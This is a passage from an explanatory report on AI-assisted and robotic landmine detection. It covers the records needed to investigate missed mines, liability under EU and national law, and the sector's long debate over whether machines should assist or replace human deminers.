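Investigators need more than the finished map to reconstruct how a mine was missed. The operator should keep the photographs, settings and full set of scores, along with the flight log, which shows any gaps in coverage. It should also keep the software that cut and resized the images, because a mine can disappear from the images at that stage.

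The operator needs a copy of the model and its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the code computed from it changes. A version name such as "2.1" is not enough, since a developer might change the model without changing its name. An independent expert with the model, the images and the settings can run the search again and see whether it produces the same map.

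The records should also show who changed the threshold, when and why. They should show which images appeared on the analyst's screen, for how long, and which marks the analyst added or removed. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell a careful review from a single click on "accept".

Training data is harder to obtain because developers often keep it secret. The authority needs to know at least which mine types the pictures showed, how many examples there were of each, and the terrain and season. An independent body could hold the full collection under seal and open it only after a serious accident. This arrangement would also preserve the evidence if the developer went bankrupt.

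Storage should not be a serious problem. If each pixel covers a square half a centimetre across, a hectare takes 400 million pixels, or about 1.2 gigabytes of uncompressed colour, and a thousand hectares takes about 1.2 terabytes. The original overlapping photographs take several times as much, but compression makes them much smaller.

The harder problem is how long the records must last. A mine can injure someone decades after a survey. By then, the company may no longer exist and computers may no longer run its software. GICHD recommends that national standards specify how long to store handover information. For an AI system, those standards would also need to require someone to keep the model working.

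### Could the farmer sue the developer under EU law?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

DataGuidance reports that the new rules cover software and count the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Any natural person harmed by a defective product is entitled to compensation, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The farmer could therefore claim compensation without having bought the software or signed a contract.

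Injured people can also ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence, as EUbusiness explains. This would help a farmer who needs the model's scores or information about its training. Courts can presume a defect in some circumstances, and liability can extend to updates, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025).

If the farmer's field were in an EU country such as Croatia, the rules could therefore apply to a commercial mine-detection tool. This is an inference with several limits.

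Broadly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a missed mine does not by itself prove a defect. If the developer sold the software to find surface mines and the farmer stepped on a buried one, the software may have worked as promised. The farmer's claim would be stronger if the developer had advertised a 95 per cent detection rate that its own tests contradicted. The farmer would also have to link the defect to the injury, for instance by showing that the authority would not have released the land if the software had marked the mine.

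The directive treats software as a product, but not information as such. A developer who supplies the detection software is therefore easier to hold liable under the directive than a contractor who supplies only a finished map, although the contractor could still be liable for negligence.

Whoever modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable for it. An operator that retrains the model on its own photographs might take over the developer's liability. Changing the threshold within the range the developer provides probably would not transfer liability in this way, though it could still be negligent.

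The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. They also exclude free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially. They probably would not cover a model that a charity built for its own surveys and never sold.

The directive's main limit for Ukraine is that it binds only EU member states. A Ukrainian farmer might be able to sue an EU developer in the developer's home country, but the court would probably apply Ukrainian law if the developer had marketed the software in Ukraine. The new EU rules might then not help the farmer.

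### Does liability require a person on the ground?

Someone can be liable for a missed mine even if no person searched the ground. Under the UNMAS standard, the state's responsibility for victims extends to cancelled land, which nobody has searched with a detector. Software cannot pay compensation or go to prison, but using it in place of human deminers need not leave victims with nobody to hold liable.

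Under strict state liability rules like those in France and Croatia, the victim does not have to identify a careless person.

The argument is stronger where liability requires wrongful conduct. GICHD explains that Islamic law generally imposes no liability for damage caused by things, because liability depends on what a person did. A court might then struggle to treat a model's error as a wrong. But people still decided to use the model and release the land. GICHD suggests that if a state declares land free of mines without proper checks, the declaration could itself count as wrongful conduct.

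A deminer can still give investigators useful evidence, for example that the detector behaved strangely or that the team ran out of time. But this does not mean the law needs a deminer to assign liability.

Requiring someone to sign the AI's map is a cheaper way to make a named person responsible for the decision, but signing does not itself detect mines. If an operator asks an analyst to approve 20 hectares in an eight-hour day, at about a thousand image tiles per hectare, the analyst has less than a second and a half for each tile. If the analyst also cannot order a ground search, the signature adds almost no protection for the farmer beyond identifying someone to blame.

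In that situation the manager who set the quota deserves more blame than the analyst, because the manager controlled how much checking was possible. A court might agree. The Sarajevo acquittals concerned warning signs, not AI, but they suggest that judges may be reluctant to convict people who lacked the means to prevent an accident.

A person who signs off on a map can take real responsibility for it only if they have enough time to examine the evidence, know what the system tends to miss, and can reject the map and send a team to search the ground. The signer could do all this from an office. A deminer sent across a field without enough time to search it would have less control, despite being on the ground.

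The threat of blame can make people more careful, but also more likely to avoid decisions. In its paper on land release, GICHD warns that people may hesitate to accept the handover of land because they fear financial claims or criminal charges. If officials refuse land that has met the agreed criteria, farmers wait longer or use it without permission.

GICHD's 2011 guide recommends strict state liability for accidents on land that an authority has formally accepted. Under that rule, a farmer injured by a mine that an AI survey missed could receive compensation without first proving whether the developer, operator or analyst made the mistake. The state could then use the records to recover the money from whoever was at fault, as Croatia's rules allowed.

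This arrangement would also give the authority a financial reason to test an AI system properly before approving it. However, developers would have less reason to be careful if the state never tried to recover the money from them, and a farmer entitled to compensation may receive little if the government cannot afford to pay. The authority could reduce both problems by requiring developers and operators to carry insurance that covers accidents after handover, if an insurer will sell it.

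## How the sector has argued over full automation

Neither the mine ban treaty nor the usual liability rules require a person to search the ground, so national authorities and their advisers have to decide how far to trust machines. Engineers began working on robots for minefields in the early 1990s, and within a few years the sector was arguing about whether robots could do the job. Most people in the sector now say that machines should assist deminers, not replace them. But they disagree about what "assist" means, and under some versions no deminer would normally enter the minefield.

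### The robots of the 1990s

Some technologists thought of robots as soon as they heard about landmines. In a 1996 talk on the website Fourmilab, one recalled thinking that minefields were better places to develop mobile robots than Antarctic volcanoes or the surface of Mars, because anyone could reach them by train and a working robot would help people at once. But the speaker wanted researchers to concentrate on sensors first, because no existing robot could cope with the variety of terrain.

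Engineers who studied the sensors closely were pessimistic. Nicoud (1997), in *Vehicles and robots for humanitarian demining*, noted that several projects had proposed autonomous robots to search for anti-personnel mines, but none had solved the sensor problem. He expected it to be several years before a tested combination of sensors could give full confidence that no mine remained. Trevelyan (1997), in *Robots and landmines*, called the widespread faith in robots misplaced and considered every proposed design too expensive for countries such as Angola or Cambodia. A year earlier, he had proposed his own demining device, which would hang from cables above the minefield. He later argued for other solutions.

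Trevelyan, Kang and Hamel (2008) explain in *Robotics in Hazardous Applications* why demining robots failed. Researchers designed walking machines and swarms, and studied how a robot that had lost a leg could leave a minefield. Many researchers thought it too dangerous to visit a clearance site, so they never saw the practical difficulties. Deminers often arrive years after the fighting, when thick vegetation covers the ground, and a robot must cut it to bring a sensor close to the soil. By 2008, remote control was the only robotics technology that deminers had put to practical use, and handling objects that way was typically about ten times less efficient than handling them directly.

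Better sensors did not solve the problem either. In 2003 an American company demonstrated a detector that was more sensitive to TNT vapour than a highly trained dog. In field trials it picked up TNT vapour everywhere in the mined area, so it could not show where the mines were. Other teams combined several sensors, hoping to use one to rule out another's false alarms, but the same ground often caused false alarms in most of them.

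That hope has since come partly true. Rabie and Basto (2026), in *Land Release Research Agenda*, a paper from the demining centre GICHD, report that an ordinary metal detector can raise up to 100 false alarms for every mine. Detectors that add ground-penetrating radar can lower this to about 40 in dry, coarse soil, but in less favourable soil the figure can still range from 100 to 1,000. These detectors also cost up to ten times as much as ordinary ones.

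Trevelyan and his co-authors also questioned the main argument for robots, that demining is too dangerous for people. In Afghanistan in 1998, deminers were injured about half as often per hour worked as American forestry workers and a third as often as American building workers. These figures cover one country in one year, and a mine injury is often much worse than a typical building-site injury. But they suggest that good procedures can make manual demining less dangerous than outsiders assume. The three engineers still thought robotics might well provide the solution in the long term.

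### Where the billion dollars went

In *Technology Research in Mine Action* (2016), Gasser estimates that researchers had spent about a billion dollars on the problem by 2000, with very little benefit to humanitarian demining. He saw many of the proposals as the European Commission's project officer for new demining technology in the early 2000s.

His main complaint is that researchers worked on the wrong task. Up to 80 per cent of the research was on improving the detection of buried mines. But his group at the University of Warwick watched deminers in Cambodia and found that they spent up to 70 per cent of their time cutting vegetation.

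If cutting vegetation takes 70 per cent of a team's day, a perfect detector that eliminated all the other work would raise output by about 43 per cent, less than the 54 per cent gained from a machine that halved the cutting time. The observations in Cambodia led to the Tempest, a small flail for cutting vegetation that a workshop in Phnom Penh could build.

The failures Gasser describes include a project whose laboratory equipment overheated during field trials in Africa, and another that spent several million euros on a method for combining sensor data that lowered the chance of detecting a mine. A professor who evaluated the second project called it a useful contribution because it had shown what did not work. Gasser agrees that it had, but points out that this did not immediately help deminers.

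The market was also too small to pay for a robot's development. Trevelyan and his co-authors estimated total spending on humanitarian demining equipment at about 20 million dollars a year. A company that won a quarter of that market and kept a fifth of its sales as profit would earn a million dollars a year, so it would need 20 years to recover a development cost of 20 million. Gasser recalls a few applicants who predicted annual sales of a single product above the world's total budget for demining equipment.

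He is not against technology. He credits satellite phones, GPS, digital cameras, laptops and better protective vests with major gains in safety or productivity. Engineers developed these for larger markets, and deminers adapted them. On this view, a drone with a cheap camera has better prospects than a purpose-built demining robot. Drones have spread much faster than such robots.

Some funders learned from these failures. TIRAMISU, a later European project with 26 research institutions and engineering companies, gave future users of the technology their own board to guide the work at every stage.

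### Dorn's case for more machines

Walter Dorn, a professor of defence studies at the Royal Military College of Canada, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Eliminating Hidden Killers* (2019), he argued that humanitarian deminers still depended on metal detectors and prodding tools from the Second World War, and that people died needlessly as a result. Western armies had developed robots and detectors to counter roadside bombs, and Dorn wanted governments to share that technology and to fund civilian development for years at a time.

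The same complaint appears in an early study for the UN, available on the United Nations University website. According to the study, armies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research, while the humanitarian side was spending nothing.

Dorn blames the slow progress on military secrecy, short-term funding and a tiny market. He also mentions exaggerated proposals and cynicism among people convinced that their current practices are good enough. Gasser would accept much of this list, but he wants an end to expensive research that repeats old mistakes, while Dorn wants more research. Both describe a gap between the laboratory and the field. Gasser says that turning a successful result into a certified product usually costs more than the original research. Funders could have spent a billion dollars on research without paying for the work needed to get promising devices into minefields.

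The military comparison is weaker than Dorn suggests. An army needs only a safe route through a minefield, but the whole field has to be cleared before a farmer can use it. Dorn acknowledges that the bombs soldiers face also tend to contain much larger plastic parts than an anti-personnel mine, so radar finds them more easily. In the late 1990s several armies paid for vehicles loaded with sensors to find mines in roads at about 30 kilometres an hour. But by 2005, according to Trevelyan and his co-authors, military planners had concluded that protecting the vehicles against explosions was more practical.

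Dorn gives one section the heading "Not Machines versus Humans, but Machines Serving Humans". The system he imagines there would leave very little for a deminer to do on the ground. A long boom or rail would extend over the edge of the field and carry four devices along it:

1. A cutter removes the vegetation.
2. A set of sensors, perhaps built into the cutter, marks suspicious objects and records their positions.
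3. An extractor digs until it exposes the object. It removes the object only after a person gives the go-ahead.
4. A last device checks for a second mine underneath, scans the lane again and presses on the ground.

The boom then moves one lane forward. If the machine meets something it cannot handle, a deminer examines it through remote cameras. Even the people who repair damaged parts would stay well outside the danger area. Dorn expected a fully autonomous, all-purpose robot to be decades away, and suggested starting on soft, even ground with few obstacles. In his system, people would still supervise, but machines would do both the search and the final check.

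He recognised that people still had advantages, including the ability to learn and an instinct for self-preservation. A note in his paper gives a reason to be careful about how people and machines share decisions. Andy Smith, the demining specialist, told him that radar had led military deminers to dismiss signals from mines they had already detected, and that they had then stepped on those mines.

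### "Missing some mines is acceptable"

By 2021 the debate had moved from robots to drones and image recognition. That April, GICHD and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held an online seminar with registrants from 43 countries. According to GICHD's *The Use of Remote Sensing and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), both organisations firmly believed that the new tools would improve decisions about where to survey and clear.

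In Chad, the charity Humanity & Inclusion and the private company Mobility Robotics flew small drones with thermal cameras over desert minefields about 30 years old and found more than 2,000 mines. John Fardoulis of Mobility Robotics told the seminar that the method could speed up clearance by years in some countries and save millions of dollars. The number of mines found leaves out those the cameras missed, so it is not a detection rate.

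Fardoulis presented thermal imaging as a survey tool, not a substitute for demining, "so missing some mines is acceptable". That is sensible as long as deminers search the ground afterwards. If a camera finds 60 per cent of the mines in a long row, surveyors can see where the row runs, and deminers will look for the rest.

The same detection rate would be far too low to justify releasing land, because no deminer would follow to find what the camera missed. Whether a tool assists or replaces deminers therefore depends partly on what an authority does when the tool finds nothing.

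Another case at the seminar showed that people sometimes accept a model's evidence in place of a search. At Skallingen, a nature reserve on the Danish coast, sand had drifted over a minefield from the Second World War. Specialists reconstructed the old terrain in three dimensions to work out how deep the mined layer lay. The clearance team could then remove the top of the dunes without searching the sand for mines, and began clearance where the model indicated danger. Denmark finished the work in 2012. The model relied on the history of one landscape, and experts in coastal change could check how it reached its results.

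GICHD returned to AI in 2024 with a three-day session in Geneva. According to CISR's *AI Innovations Reshape Future of Mine Action Efforts* (2024), which relays a report from the Khmer Times, the regional mine action centre for Southeast Asia considered AI critical to future demining and wanted to lead in adopting it. The report also warns that AI is not a magic solution and works best alongside experienced staff. It highlights chatbots that teach people about mines, assistants that answer field workers' questions and tools for deciding which needs are most urgent. The session's talk of transforming clearance went well beyond these uses, since none of them involves searching the ground.

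The question of empty results became practical when the 2026 land-release standard accepted properly trialled remote sensing as technical survey. Rabie and Basto now ask what protocols and quality checks would allow drone data to support the cancellation or reduction of land. They also report "institutional reluctance" to use aerial surveys this way. If authorities overcome it, more land could go back to farmers without a deminer searching it, though nobody in the discussion has proposed replacing deminers.

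### The case for taking people out

Some engineers have openly aimed for full automation. *Designing robots to detect and deactivate landmines*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the agency's project to build a swarm of autonomous robots that would find, deactivate and dispose of mines. A robot would spray a red line to mark a lane as dangerous, then follow the line and paint over it in white to show local people that the lane was safe.

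A team member argues that autonomous robots belong in work that is dull, dirty or dangerous for people, and that demining is all three. Dullness is the most interesting of the three because it suggests that people may also be less reliable than machines. An early MIT Technology Review article about detection research explains that a deminer who has dug up hundreds of harmless scraps may lose patience just once, misjudge the next object and die. A machine does not get bored, which would be an advantage if its sensors were as good as a deminer's.

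The white line goes further than most proposals. Villagers would presumably start walking where the robot had painted it, so in practice the line would serve as a declaration that the land was safe. A national authority could still insist on inspecting the lane first. CSIRO's account describes what the team hoped to build and gives no reason to think that the sensor problem Nicoud described had been solved.

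Others are open to more automation but do not claim that today's machines can clear a field and declare it safe by themselves. Paul Heslop, the UN adviser, wants the sector to discuss leaving some minefields for safer autonomous machines, and Kentaro Imai hopes that his compressed-air excavator will help to automate demining.

### What "assist" leaves for people to do

The table shows what work several participants in the debate would give to machines and what stake each has in the answer. For organisations already working in the field, it describes what they do now.

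| Who | Their stake | Work for machines | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasser | Independent consultant | Planning, translation, training; detection only after rigorous trials | Finding individual mines, for now |
| Dorn | Academic, with money from a Canadian peace group | Cutting, detecting, digging and checking the lane again | Supervising from a distance and approving each removal |
| HALO Trust | Employs deminers and runs machines | Scanning aerial images, cutting vegetation, sifting soil | Operating the machines and searching on foot |
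| Norwegian People's Aid | Employs surveyors and deminers | Marking suspicious objects in drone pictures | Reviewing the marks, drawing boundaries and clearing land |
| Ukraine's Demining Cluster | Developed the Sapper's Assistant robot | Entering first, identifying threats and carrying tools to deal with them | Deciding what to do, from a distance |
| IOS | Makes the compressed-air excavator | Exposing buried objects | Finding the spot and lifting the mine |

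Norwegian People's Aid and Ukraine's Demining Cluster could both say that their technology assists deminers, although the charity's software leaves all the physical clearance to people and the cluster's robot could take over most of it. This difference would matter greatly to a deminer who fears an explosion. A farmer might care more about whether anyone searched the ground where the machine found nothing, and could not tell that from the word "assist" in either case.

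Rabie and Basto recommend a "toolbox" rather than a choice between people and machines, since no single method suits every kind of ordnance and terrain. One of their research questions is how to improve or partly automate remotely operated digging machines. Most of the deaths that operators reported to an international accident database between 1977 and 2024 happened while deminers were investigating signals by hand. This is a strong reason to let machines dig, but it is little evidence about whether they should search. Digging is also easier to hand over to machines than searching, because if the digger fails to expose an object, the operator still knows that the signal needs an explanation.

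Financial interest does not reliably predict a speaker's position on full automation. The Demining Cluster says its robots will not replace deminers, although it would seem to gain from claiming that they will. One likely reason is that the customers for such robots employ deminers. Another is that a company can sell a robot that assists deminers by showing that it saves time, but to sell a replacement it would have to show how many mines the robot misses.

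### Jobs, budgets and habits

Critics suspect that the sector is cautious because automation threatens its jobs and income. Their suspicion has some basis. King's College London's *How to achieve a post landmine world* lists raising money and gaining public recognition among the motives that have kept people in the field from agreeing on the problem. Charities that employ thousands of deminers could lose work to machines, and officials who approve a machine risk blame if it fails.

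Gasser openly defends deminers' jobs. Deminers usually come from the affected country, and their wages support shops and small businesses there. He argues that it makes no sense to send this money to a rich country's technology industry for a small saving per square metre. Dorn, who wants far more machines, also counts deminers' wages as a benefit.

Suppose clearing a field by hand costs 100,000 dollars, including 70,000 in local wages, and a machine can do it for 90,000, including 20,000 in local wages. The donor saves 10,000 dollars, but the local economy loses 50,000 in wages. Now suppose the machine costs 50,000 per field, still with 20,000 in local wages. The original budget then clears two fields and pays 40,000 in wages. The local economy loses 30,000 in wages but gains a second cleared field, which could be worth far more over the years.

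Gasser's argument is therefore reasonable when the saving is small, as he says, but much weaker when it is large. It also assumes that deminers would otherwise earn little or nothing. Even if they would, their wages are a poor reason to keep them digging beside mines if a machine could do it, because a donor could pay the same people to operate the machine or rebuild a road.

The best evidence of excessive caution is the sector's slowness to adopt simple improvements that did not threaten jobs. In 1999 a team of students found that a prodder with an oval cross-section needs much less force in hard soil than a round one. Pushing hard is a known cause of accidents, and the tool was cheap and simple, yet by 2016 few organisations had adopted it. GICHD's directory entry *University of Western Australia Department of Mechanical and Materials Engineering* quotes Trevelyan's research group as saying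 that deminers never used many of its simple improvements, although these would have brought significant savings.

An oval prodder does not threaten anyone's job, so if organisations ignored it, habit and poor communication are better explanations than self-interest. Both could also delay the adoption of a good AI system. Gasser wonders whether practitioners reject ideas because they come from outside.

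Promoters of technology have interests too. Trevelyan writes in *Landmine research* (2004) that some aid projects existed because someone needed a market for a demining technology, regardless of what deminers needed. Smith recalls that researchers had to "talk up" an idea to get the money to find out whether it had any potential. He did not feel betrayed when they failed to deliver. Officials derided a group of ideas that included drone surveys, and he thinks a few of them had real potential.

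The failures of the 1990s are a good reason to demand evidence about today's systems, but they don't show whether those systems work. Many of the old projects failed because they cost too much, broke down in the heat or could not get through vegetation. A cheap drone avoids the cost problem and, to some extent, the other two, although plants still hide mines from its camera. Buried plastic mines also remain hard to find. The failure of earlier robots is a weak argument for rejecting drones, but it is reasonable to ask how many mines a drone misses, a question researchers should have answered about their own systems in the 1990s.

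According to Rabie and Basto, metal detectors are the only detection technology with their own testing protocol in the international standards, and that protocol dates from 2003. Without an accepted test for drones and AI, authorities find it hard to authorise them, whatever officials think about jobs or technology. The new land-release standard calls for a proper trial, but the sector has not agreed on what that trial should involve.

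The two sides want much the same thing on testing. Dorn calls for an organisation that would test devices independently and publish the results. Gasser wants standard training data and criteria for success that researchers and deminers have agreed in advance. Paying for this will be difficult, because funding cycles are short and donors have little tolerance for experiments. An international programme for testing demining equipment, with a secretariat in Brussels, had closed by the time Dorn wrote.
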